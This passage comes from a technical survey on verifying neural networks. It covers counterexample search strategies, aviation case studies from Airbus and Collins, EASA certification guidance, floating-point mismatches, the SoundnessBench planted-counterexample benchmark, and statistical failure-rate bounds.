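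|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 2 to 100 | 50 | 49 | 34 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neither method is better on every benchmark. On the sentence classifiers, gradient search found every known violation and SobolBox found fewer than a third of them. Both tools found all eight violations in the benchmark with 792 inputs, so the number of inputs does not fully explain the difference.

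The 3-SAT networks show the value of knowing where counterexamples can lie. Their counterexamples exist only where every input is exactly 0 or 1. These points have no volume, so uniform sampling of real numbers would never hit one. SobolBox has a separate mode for binary problems that rounds its samples to 0 or 1. (The organisers penalised SuperSimple for 14 more answers on this benchmark.)

ACAS Xu still has a few violations that are hard for some searches to find. Four of the 47 known violations are missing from FFN's table: three of property 2 and one of property 7. If the competition's results list the problems in the benchmark's usual order, at least three of these four are among the five that SobolBox missed.

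Sampling can still find counterexamples. The verifier NNV first runs a simulation-guided search with a fixed number of samples and uses proof methods only if that search fails. It reported all 47 violations in 7 to 9 seconds each, while each of its proofs took more than 17 seconds. The similar times for the violations suggest that the initial search found every one.

### Searching where the verifier stopped

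All of these searches can start from scratch or from the results of a verification attempt. A verifier that stops partway through branch and bound has proved the property on some subregions. It also has a list of undecided subregions, a lower bound on the margin in each, and usually a candidate counterexample at the input where that bound is lowest.

The simplest way to use this is to sample only the open subregions, since the proved ones contain no counterexamples. If violations fill a share v of the whole region and the open subregions fill a share u, a uniform sample from them hits a violation with probability v/u.

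In the five-dimensional example, v was 10^−10, and a million samples had about one chance in 10,000 of hitting the small cube. Suppose a verifier has proved the property everywhere except in one box with sides of 0.1 that contains the cube. Then u is 10^−5, each sample drawn from the box hits the cube with probability 10^−5, and a million samples find it with probability 99.995%. For the spike network, proofs on the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.502 to 1 would leave only the interval between 0.5 and 0.502 undecided, and half of the inputs there are counterexamples.

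Sampling is easy when the open subregions are boxes, as in VERAPAK. It is harder when the verifier splits on neurons, because each subregion is then the set of inputs that turn certain neurons on and others off. This set can have an awkward shape, and finding even one input inside it may take some computation. The suspect inputs are useful here as starting points for gradient descent.

When there are many open subregions, the search also has to decide which to try first. Oliva, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives each one a suspiciousness score. A proved subregion scores minus infinity and one with a confirmed counterexample scores plus infinity. For the rest,

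score = λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × p/p_min

Here p is the subregion's lower bound on the margin, which is negative because the subregion is still open, and p_min is the most negative such bound. Depth is the number of neuron splits that led to the subregion, K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.5.

A more negative bound raises the score because it allows a worse violation. But the bound may be negative only because it is loose. Splitting tightens it, so a negative bound is more likely to reflect a real violation after many splits.

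For example, suppose a network has 10 ReLU neurons and a p_min of −2.1. A subregion at depth 1 with a bound of −2.0 scores 0.05 + 0.476 = 0.526. One at depth 4 with a bound of −1.4 scores 0.2 + 0.333 = 0.533, so Oliva tries it first even though its bound is less negative. In a network with thousands of neurons, depth/K stays close to zero for any tree the verifier can explore in practice, so the score depends almost entirely on the bound.

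Oliva has two versions. The greedy one always goes to the open subregion with the highest score. The other uses an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices early on and fewer later. At each fork, if the scores of the two branches differ by d, it picks a branch at random with probability exp(−d/T) and otherwise uses the scores. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. For a difference of 0.05, the search picks at random about 95% of the time at first, but only about once in 2,000 choices after 500 rounds.

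Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of Oliva on 690 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510. The same verifier without the ordering solved 276, while α,β-CROWN solved 307 and NeuralSAT 343. The comparison with the unordered verifier is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the order. The machine had 8 processor cores, and the researchers don't mention a graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN is designed to use.

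Greedy Oliva had a median speed-up of 2.2 times over the unordered verifier, but in the worst case it was about 50 times slower. A score based on bounds is only a guess about where the counterexamples are, so following it strictly can lead the search away from them.

Randomness gives some protection against this. The annealing version solved 11 problems that the greedy one did not, although the greedy one solved 40 that the annealing version missed. On one violated property, ABONN, an earlier method that explores the subregions by a fixed policy, found no counterexample even after running past the time limit. Repeated runs of the annealing version, each with different random choices, did find one.

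## Where the search fits in the order of work, and how a counterexample is confirmed

Oliva searches for counterexamples while it builds its proof. The search can also run before a proof is attempted, or after the verifier has stopped without an answer. Each order saves different work, but someone always has to check that a reported counterexample is real.

### Before, during or after the proof attempt

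Searching for a counterexample first avoids a proof attempt on every property the search refutes. NNV and SuperSimple both search first. However, every true property then also goes through a search that cannot succeed. Searching first reduces the total time if the search time per property is less than the share of properties refuted multiplied by the time a proof attempt on one of them would take. For example, if a search takes one second and a proof attempt takes a minute, the search must refute more than one property in 60.

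When search and proof alternate, each can shorten the other. A failed bound gives a suspect input to test, and a test can show that a proof attempt is pointless. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses tests in this second way for aircraft collision avoidance. The method divides the possible encounters into cells and looks for cells in which the network gives the same advisory throughout. It first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners get different advisories, no proof can succeed, so the method can split the cell without calling the verifier. The corner checks also help it choose where to split, which leaves fewer cells at the end.

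Search and proof can also run side by side, as in Agate, which gives an answer as soon as either one succeeds. But Ladner and colleagues report that both parts of Agate use the graphics processor on all but very small models, so they compete for the same hardware.

Searching last, and only on undecided properties, needs the fewest searches. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 209 of 3,373 problems without a correct answer, so a later search would have had to cover only those. However, this leaves the proved properties untested, and testing them can expose a faulty verifier. The tool ACT does this kind of check by comparing sampled runs of the network with the bounds it has computed. An output outside those bounds reveals an error in the verifier. A quick search on proved properties is therefore worthwhile.

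### When a second search is worth running

Many verifiers run their own search for counterexamples, so when a verifier times out on a property, that search has often already been tried without finding one. Repeating the same search usually helps little, because the first run has already found counterexamples for most of the properties on which it works well.

Suppose 1,000 properties are false, and gradient descent reaches a violation from one random start in 20 for half of them and from one in 10,000 for the other half. A search with 128 starts per property finds counterexamples to about 506 of the properties, of which about six are from the harder half. A second search, with 128 new starts for each of the remaining 494, finds about seven more.

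A hundred times as many starts would find about 72% of the hard ones. The original 128 starts would find the same share if the verifier had narrowed the undecided part to 1% of the region and that part contained all the useful starting points.

Changing the search method can help as much, because a violation that is hard for one method to find may be easy for another. On the competition's sentence classifiers, running SuperSimple after SobolBox would have added 459 counterexamples, while running SobolBox after SuperSimple would have added none.

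Repeating a search unchanged is useful when the first failure was bad luck. For example, after one of FFN's four failures on network 1_6, a second attempt would very probably have succeeded. But if the second run uses the same random numbers as the first, it will fail again.

### The Airbus study: attack, bounds, exact solver

Airbus used to check the stability of its networks by sampling inputs around a test point, which was slow and covered only part of the neighbourhood. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) replaced this with a sequence of three methods.

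Their networks predict 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. The networks stand in for a slow physical simulation so that engineers can plan maintenance for each aircraft individually. They are small, with two hidden layers of 165 neurons, and were research prototypes at the time.

The property is local stability around a test point. Each load may vary by up to 5%. A predicted stress of 10 or less, ignoring its sign, may then change by at most 1, and a larger one by at most 5%. If any of the 81 outputs can break its limit, the point is unstable. With 1,000 test points, each network has 1,000 properties to check, and they go through three stages:

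1. **Attack.** Projected gradient descent takes 20 steps to try to push an output past its upper or lower limit. One success on any output refutes the property.
2. **Bounds.** CROWN, a fast bounding method, computes guaranteed output ranges for the points that survived the attack. It can prove stability but cannot refute it.
3. **Exact solver.** A mixed-integer linear program describes the network with linear constraints and on/off variables for the ReLU neurons. It settles the remaining points, with a limit of 300 seconds each.

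Ducoffe and colleagues give full results for two networks, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500:

| Stage | 2 epochs: points settled | Time | 500 epochs: points settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 violated | 10.7 s | 448 violated | 11.5 s |
| Bounds | 554 proved | 2.0 s | 529 proved | 1.9 s |
| Exact solver | 4 proved | 3.9 s | 23 proved | 307 s |
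| All three in sequence | 1,000 | 16.6 s | 1,000 | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone | 1,000 | 267 s | 1,000 | 1,091 s |

The sequence was 16 times faster than the exact solver alone on the first network and 3.4 times faster on the second. None of the points reached the time limit.

On the first network, the attack accounted for nearly all of the time saved. The attack and the exact solver together took 19.8 seconds, while the bounds and the exact solver took 267, no better than the solver alone. The solver starts by computing bounds itself, and these were enough for all but four of the stable points. On its own, the solver spent most of its time on unstable points, which the attack could refute much faster. On the second network, both early stages mattered. Removing the bounds raised the total from 320 to 580 seconds, and removing the attack raised it to 827.

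Attacking first may not be the fastest order. CROWN took 3.3 seconds on all 1,000 points for the first network, and the attack could then have skipped more than half of them. If the attack takes equally long on every point, running CROWN first would save between four and five seconds on each network. That is over a quarter of the total time for the first network but hardly noticeable for the second. Ducoffe and colleagues mention this order but give no times for it.

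On these two networks, the attack found every unstable point, but Airbus could know this only because later stages proved all the others stable. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, reports the same result but warns that attacks do not show that a network has no vulnerabilities. The violations may have been unusually easy to find, because about 44% of the points were unstable. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find as training makes the networks more stable.

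These results cover the surroundings of 1,000 test points. They do not establish stability elsewhere in the input space.

### The Collins method: an error bound in every region

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, has a method that aims to cover the whole input space. It suits networks that approximate a function of a few inputs with known limits. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes the method, which divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region.

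The solver uses abstract interpretation, which computes bounds, so a failed proof leaves a region undecided. The method then samples or generates new data in that region, divides the region into smaller ones and tries again. It uses heuristics to choose divisions that need as little new data as possible.

A simple example shows why smaller regions and new data help. Suppose a function never decreases, and the data give its value as 2 at one end of a region and 3 at the other. The error threshold is 0.6. If the network's computed range is 1.9 to 3.1, the error could be as large as 1.1, so the proof fails. Suppose a new data point in the middle gives the value 2.5. In the lower half, the function then lies between 2 and 2.5. If the network's computed range there is 1.95 to 2.55, the error cannot exceed 0.55, so the proof succeeds for that half.

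New data can also refute the property. If the function's value at the middle point were 2.2 and the network's output there were 2.9, the error would be 0.7, and no further division could produce a proof. Refinement can therefore also serve as a search for counterexamples, although Clavière presents it as a way to reach a proof.

Clavière describes only one step for regions that stay undecided, which is to refine them further. The published summary of the talk gives no limit on refinement and doesn't say what to do if a region can never be proved. Clavière reports that one avionics network was verified successfully. If a network still had undecided regions, the guarantee would cover only the proved ones. The system could compute the original function directly in the undecided regions, or its developers could estimate how often inputs fall there.

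### What aviation guidance takes as evidence

Collins also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). It explores how formal methods, meaning mathematical proof techniques such as verification, could help certify machine learning. Because it is a research report, EASA is not bound to accept the kinds of evidence it proposes.

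According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended. Collins tried them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that statistical methods were used in that trial to check the quality of the data, and formal methods to check properties such as stability. EASA's summary adds that the tools still need to scale to larger networks.

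The objectives for a company seeking approval come from EASA's concept paper on machine learning. Several objectives in Issue 2, published in 2024, concern proofs and tests:

| What the applicant should verify | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|
| The trained network meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements, and an analysis showing that the tests cover all of them |
| It stays stable under disturbances such as sensor noise | Normal, edge and corner cases across the whole intended range of use |
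| It is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, including adversarial ones; formal methods are "promising" but limited to local evaluations |
| Conversion for the target hardware has not harmed its properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |

None of these objectives refers to a property that a verifier left undecided. A passing simulation can contribute to the test cases, but it doesn't supply the missing formal proof.

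The Airbus study fits the description of formal methods as local, since it checked the surroundings of individual points. The Collins method goes beyond such local checks, but only for networks with few inputs. For these simple networks, Cofer lists three ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour: formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. As with the spike network, dense testing can amount to a proof if the developers also know how steeply the network's output can change. Cofer thinks complex networks, such as those that process images, cannot yet meet these objectives.

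The concept paper also suggests using solvers to find adversarial inputs and retraining the network on them. Retraining produces a different network, so the developers have to repeat the proofs and tests. The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026.

### Running the deployed network on a claimed counterexample

A verifier works on its own representation of the network and does its own arithmetic. The version in service may have gone through a conversion to another file format or to less precise numbers. To confirm that a counterexample applies to the deployed network, a tester can do the following:

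1. Write the input in the number format that the deployed network receives, and check that it still lies in the region.
2. Run the deployed network on it, with the usual software and hardware.
3. Check the condition on the outputs of that run.

The first step matters for inputs on the edge of the region. If the region ends at 0.1, a verifier may report exactly 0.1 as a counterexample, but the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, which is just outside the region.

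In the last step, the tester should ignore any outputs that the verifier reported. The competition's organisers did so because some tools omitted them or gave values that differed from the reference run. The reported input can also be wrong. For example, a late bug in Agate's counterexample processing made some of its counterexamples invalid.

A confirmed counterexample may matter little for certification if the input could never occur. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu argues that counterexamples are not meaningful for certification if they fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is designed. Engineers often approximate that domain by taking the range of each input separately, but this admits impossible combinations, such as the air temperature of a hot runway at cruising altitude. Liu proposes using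 the convex hull of the data instead, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. It excludes many impossible combinations, and current verifiers can handle it, but it may also exclude rare conditions missing from the data.

The 2026 competition applied the same kind of check, with a fixed reference run in place of a deployed network. The organisers ran each submitted input on a processor with one version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running neural networks. For the property that an output stays below 0.5, their rule works like this:

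| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Label | Can overrule another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 0.50003 | Correct | Yes |
| Inside the region | 0.49995 | Correct with tolerance | No |
| Inside the region | 0.4998 | Incorrect | No |
| Slightly outside the region | Any value | Incorrect | No |

The output 0.49995 is within the tolerance of 0.0001, which exists because a small difference in arithmetic could explain such a miss.

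The organisers no longer allow a tolerance on the input because it could make a false counterexample count as valid. For example, suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property is that its output never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 1. This property is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit 1.0001 as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Using the same software version every time makes the verdicts reproducible, but a different runtime could still give a different verdict on a borderline input. A team that checks its own network has a better reference, because it can use the software version it will deploy.

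### Why a proof and a run can disagree

A proof about real numbers may not hold for the running program, as with SoftSign, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers.

Consider this network for inputs between 0.9 and 1:

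y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In real arithmetic the large numbers cancel and y equals x, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so y is 0 for every input in the region.

The mathematical network therefore satisfies the property that y is at least 0.5, and this can be correctly proved, yet every 32-bit run violates it. For the opposite property, that y is at most 0.5, an exact solver would correctly report x = 0.9 as a counterexample, but the tester could not confirm it because the run gives 0.

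The same network file can also produce slightly different outputs on different runtimes and processors, because they may add the terms of a layer in different orders, and the order affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218.

In a typical trained network, the differences are far smaller than in this example and matter only when the margin is close to zero. Searches often produce such small margins because they stop as soon as the margin reaches zero. Running the search a little longer may yield a counterexample with a clearly negative margin, which is more likely to hold on every machine. If the deployed network does not confirm a counterexample, the property remains undecided for that version, and the failed input is a good starting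 point for a new search.

A proof can leave room for rounding in a similar way. If the developers show that the deployed output never differs from the real-number output by more than 0.0001, and prove that the real-number output stays below 0.4999, then the deployed output stays below 0.5. The verifier also computes its bounds in floating point, so its own calculations must allow for rounding too. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but do not say this about its graphics-processor mode.

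## Counterexamples that strong searches miss

When a verifier leaves a property undecided and a search finds no counterexample, there is usually no way to tell whether one exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty by training networks to make mistakes at inputs chosen in advance. They built the benchmark to catch verifiers that claim to have proved false properties, but it also shows how searches perform when a counterexample is known to exist.

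### Planting the counterexamples

The benchmark has 26 small networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their inputs are lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, each list with a random label of 0 or 1. Each network has 20 local-robustness properties, with a radius of 0.2 or 0.5. For each of ten of these properties, Zhou and colleagues picked a point in the region to become a counterexample. They shifted every input value by at least 98% of the permitted amount, so the point lies near a corner of the region.

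Training then had two goals:

- **At the planted point, the wrong label should win by 0.01.** A larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find, so the training did not push for more. This target is still a hundred times the 0.0001 that the 2026 competition allows for rounding.
- **At every other point an attack can find, the correct label should win.** In each round, projected gradient descent looked for violations and the training corrected the network there. Correcting one point tended to undo earlier corrections, so each round also reused the points from up to 300 recent rounds.

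All 26 networks gave the wrong label at all ten of their planted points, so the benchmark has 260 properties known to be false. Zhou and colleagues attacked each property with 1,000 restarts of projected gradient descent at 5,000 steps per restart, or up to five million steps in total. This is 50 times as many as in the search that screened the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. They also ran AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. Neither attack found a counterexample for 206 of the 260 properties.

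The attacks succeeded on 54 properties, or 21%. Four networks account for 34 of these successes. On the other 22 networks, the attacks refuted only 20 of 220 false properties, or 9%.

### Why the attacks failed

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input they could find, where distance is the largest change to any single input value. The distance averaged 0.00026 for a convolutional network whose region is 1 wide in each dimension, and 0.00073 for a vision transformer whose region is 0.4 wide.

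The convolutional network has 25 inputs. If its violations filled a cube reaching 0.00026 in every direction from the planted point, they would take up about 10^−82 of the region. The real patch may reach further in some directions, but random sampling has no realistic chance of finding a patch anywhere near this small.

The training probably also removed most of the slopes that a gradient search could have followed to the patch. Whenever an attack found a violation near a planted point, the training corrected the network there, so later attacks were less likely to succeed by the same route.

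### What the verifiers reported

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 properties with hidden counterexamples, allowing 100 seconds for each. The published percentages imply that α,β-CROWN found 10 counterexamples when it split on neurons and 7 when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT found 6 and 10, respectively. PyRAT found none, and neither version of Marabou can have found more than 21.

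The clearest results come from the 16 convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks without pooling layers, because no verifier claimed a false proof on them. These networks have 137 hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, found three of them when splitting on neurons and left the other 134 properties undecided. All 134 are false, although a very long search found no counterexamples to them.

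The same 16 networks have 160 properties without a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of these and left 102 undecided, and the attacks found no violation of any of them. Many of the 102 may well hold, but someone with only the verifier and attack results could not tell them from the 134 false ones.

On other networks, the benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported as proven up to ten false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. Both tools compute bounds with the software package auto_LiRPA, which always treated the step from one block to the next as equal to the block size. When the two differed, it produced wrong bounds without a warning. The package's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

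The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. The cause is unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, an external optimisation program. Marabou had also reported proofs of every property in the 2023 competition's vision-transformer benchmark, a result that turned out to be unsound. No participant had found a counterexample to any of those properties, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the mistake.

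A verifier can also pass this benchmark and still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues made two verifiers discard a random share of the subregions still to be checked. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%.

Other methods can find some counterexamples that are hidden from gradient attacks. The 2026 competition included a version of the benchmark with two larger networks and 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple's gradient search found no violations on it, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Vibecheck's result is better evidence than α,β-CROWN's, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark.

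### Whether it happens without planting

These networks were trained to hide their violations, and ordinary networks are not, so the results may not carry over. The experiments give this objection some support, because hiding a chosen counterexample evidently takes some effort. When the training used only the newest attack points, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden in any of 20 training runs. Without the 0.01 target for the wrong label's lead, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. However, these counts cover only the planted points, so they would not include a violation that arose by accident and escaped the attacks.

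Despite this objection, the 134 false properties show that an undecided property can be false even when a strong search finds no counterexample. They do not show how often it would be wrong to infer that a property holds from a failed search on networks that were not trained to hide counterexamples.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from such networks, in a study of robots that navigate using a trained network. The researchers asked whether a robot could return to its starting state after k steps and so repeat those steps forever. They gave Marabou k copies of the network, with constraints linking each action to the next state and requiring the last state to equal the first. Marabou then searched different parts of the input space in parallel.

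It found loops in networks trained with leading methods, where searches based on gradients or optimisation had found none. Such loops also occurred on the real robot, so they were not just artefacts of the mathematical model. Wu and colleagues, who develop Marabou, do not say how many loops the other searches missed or how long those searches ran. The finding shows that a gradient search can miss violations that nobody planted, but not how often this happens.

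The networks in the 2026 competition's power-flow benchmark predict how to operate an electricity grid, and the properties limit how badly a prediction may break the grid's constraints. The designers adjusted the input ranges and the limits until a simple gradient search found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN later settled 68 of the 69 properties, proving 62 of them (91%) and refuting six. SuperSimple found none of the six counterexamples.

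The meaning of a pass differs greatly between the three sets of properties for which later results are available:

| Properties that passed a search | Search | Known to hold | Known to be false | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 1,000 starts of 100 steps | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power flow | Simple gradient search | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Planted counterexamples | 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack | 0 | 206 | 0 |

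The counts in the first two rows are from α,β-CROWN. The longest search has the worst record because every property in that row was false. How strongly a pass suggests that a property is true therefore depends on the set of properties tested as well as on the search.

SobolBox's sampling-based claims of proof offer another rough measure. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues accepted 1,122 of these claims and counted 55 of the tool's results as wrong or missing a valid counterexample. Even if all 55 were false claims of proof, they would make up less than 5% of the 1,177 total. But when the organisers also accepted counterexamples whose outputs came within a millionth of a violation, the number of wrong results rose to 437, or 37% of that total. So hundreds of the properties that SobolBox had passed were at or very close to the point of violation.

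### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule combines these considerations. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the property holds. Let d be the detection probability, which is the chance that the search finds a counterexample if the property is false. A true property always passes, provided that someone confirms every reported counterexample. A false one passes with probability 1 − d. After a pass, the probability that the property holds is

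q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

For example, suppose half of 1,000 undecided properties hold, so q is 0.5. One search has a detection probability of 0.95, and the other has 0.21, the rate at which the attacks succeeded on the planted set.

| | d = 0.95 | d = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| True properties that pass | 500 | 500 |
| False properties that pass | 25 | 395 |
| Share of passing properties that hold | 500/525, about 0.95 | 500/895, about 0.56 |

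A pass from the first search raises the probability that the property holds from 0.5 to 0.95, while a pass from the second barely changes it. In each case, a pass multiplies the odds that the property holds by 1/(1 − d), which is 20 for the first search and less than 1.3 for the second.

A high probability after a pass can also come mostly from the starting estimate q. If q is 0.9, a pass with d = 0.21 raises the probability only to 0.92. The share of decided properties that hold is a poor source for q, because undecided properties tend to be the ones that hold or fail narrowly. If q and d are both below 1, the probability after a pass is also below 1.

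Repeating a search adds less evidence than the formula seems to imply. In the earlier example of 1,000 false properties, a first gradient search refuted about 506 and a second only seven more. If the same batch also contains 1,000 true properties, the share of passing properties that are true is 1,000/1,494 after the first search and 1,000/1,487 after the second, or about 0.67 both times. Using d = 0.506 for both searches would give 0.80, which is too high because the second search has a much lower d.

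### Why detection probability is hard to measure

To measure d, a tester has to run the search on a set of properties known to be false and count how many it refutes. Nobody knows which of the undecided properties are false.

The usual substitute is to count violations that some tool has found, but this leaves out those that every tool missed. SuperSimple's gradient search in the 2026 competition shows how much that can matter:

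| Benchmark | Known violations | Found by SuperSimple | d if no others exist | Problems still open | d if all of those are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| TinyImageNet | 39 | 35 | 0.90 | up to 22 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 1.00 | up to 40 | 0.45 |

Only the ACAS Xu figure is complete, because tools have settled every problem in that benchmark. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found every known violation, but its true detection probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

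A detection rate measured on known violations may not apply to a team that searches only after α,β-CROWN has stopped. That team needs the detection probability on the properties α,β-CROWN left undecided. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN left 40 undecided and SuperSimple refuted none of them, so either SuperSimple missed every violation among the 40 or there were none to find. The perfect score on the 33 known violations doesn't show which.

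Planting violations avoids the problem of unknown answers, but the result depends on how they were planted and can change when the same network is retrained. Zhou and colleagues trained one convolutional design five times with different random seeds. The number of counterexamples that stayed hidden ranged from four to all ten, so the attacks' success rate on that design varied from 0% to 60%. The overall figure of 0.21 therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary networks as a general property of gradient attacks.

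A team can get a more relevant estimate from its own networks. It can run the verifier with a short time limit, search for counterexamples to all the properties left undecided, and then run the verifier for much longer on the same properties. The share of violations found by the long run that the search missed is an estimate of how often the search misses counterexamples of moderate difficulty. Some properties will probably still be undecided, and the team would have to assume that the search works as well on those as on the easier ones.

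## What a sample without failures says about the failure rate

A team that can't measure a search's detection probability can still support a weaker claim. It can bound the failure rate by running the network on inputs drawn at random from the input distribution. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that such claims suit neural networks better than universal ones, because a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may be good enough in practice.

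### Deriving the bound

Let p be the failure rate. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean sample becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular harm. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

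| Passes, with no failures | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002995 | 0.0003 |

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence in the bound means that if the failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but calculating that probability requires first saying how likely the various rates were before the test.

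### A correct bound for a false property

A team that tests the spike network g on 1,000 uniformly random inputs has about a 37% chance of finding no failure. If it finds none, it can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.003. That statement is correct, because the true rate is 0.001, but the property that g stays below 0.5 everywhere is still false.

A larger sample lowers the bound but doesn't change this. With 3,000 inputs, the network passes in about 5% of campaigns, and the bound is then 0.000998, just below the true rate. A 95% confidence level allows the bound to be wrong in these 5% of campaigns. The other 95% find a counterexample, which proves that the property is false but doesn't determine the failure rate. For a sample of n inputs with exactly one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

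### The conditions on the sample

**A failure-rate bound applies only to the input distribution that was sampled.** The bound of 0.003 on the spike network holds for uniform inputs, but if the inputs in use all fall between 0.5005 and 0.5015, the network fails every time. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 cases for a program that turns written descriptions into engineering models, and limits its claim of a failure rate below about 0.5% to the mixture of cases and language models it tested.

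A team can sometimes adjust for a mismatch between its test cases and the cases expected in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and weights each class's results by how often the class should occur in use. If no test fails, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights, so the team has to bound each class's failure rate separately. Suppose it ran 900 tests in clear weather and 100 in rain, all without failure, but expects rain 40% of the time. With 97.5% confidence for each class, which gives at least 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the failure rate is at most 0.0041 in clear weather and 0.036 in rain. Weighting these bounds by expected use gives an overall bound of 0.017, almost six times the 0.003 obtained by treating all 1,000 tests as one sample.

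**The draws must be independent.** If the network has no memory, drawing each input separately is enough, but recorded data is rarely independent. If a team tests 1,000 camera frames from ten flights, and all the frames from one flight tend to pass or fail together, the team has closer to ten results than 1,000. Ten passes give an upper bound of 0.26 on the failure rate.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures can cluster because a system's inputs drift into a failure region and stay there, because a first failure corrupts the software's internal state, or because conditions get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. They find that assuming test results are independent sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic and sometimes does no harm. In some scenarios, a series of tests with no failures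 gives less confidence than a series with a few. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which an unbroken run of passes does not rule out.

If a team uses the results to decide when to stop testing, its bound on the failure rate has to allow for that. The zero-failure bound does, as long as the team claims nothing after a failure. Suppose the team stops whenever it likes and, if all n inputs so far have passed, claims that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true failure rate is p, this claim is wrong only when n is large enough that (1 − p)^n is below 0.05, and a network has less than a 5% chance of getting through that many inputs without a failure.

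Continuing to test after a failure can invalidate the bound. If the team restarts its count after each failure, it will eventually reach 1,000 passes in a row, whatever the failure rate. A network that fails on one input in 200 needs about 30,000 runs on average, which takes seconds. Switching formulas after a failure is a subtler mistake. A team that wants a bound of 0.003 could stop at about 1,000 inputs if none has failed, and otherwise go on to about 1,580 and use the one-failure bound. A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.003 would pass either test alone only 5% of the time, but using the two together raises that to about 7.6%. Ray and Thakkar (2026) warn in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that the widely used Hoeffding and Wilson bounds are valid only at a fixed sample size. They use a newer kind of bound that stays valid no matter when the test stops.

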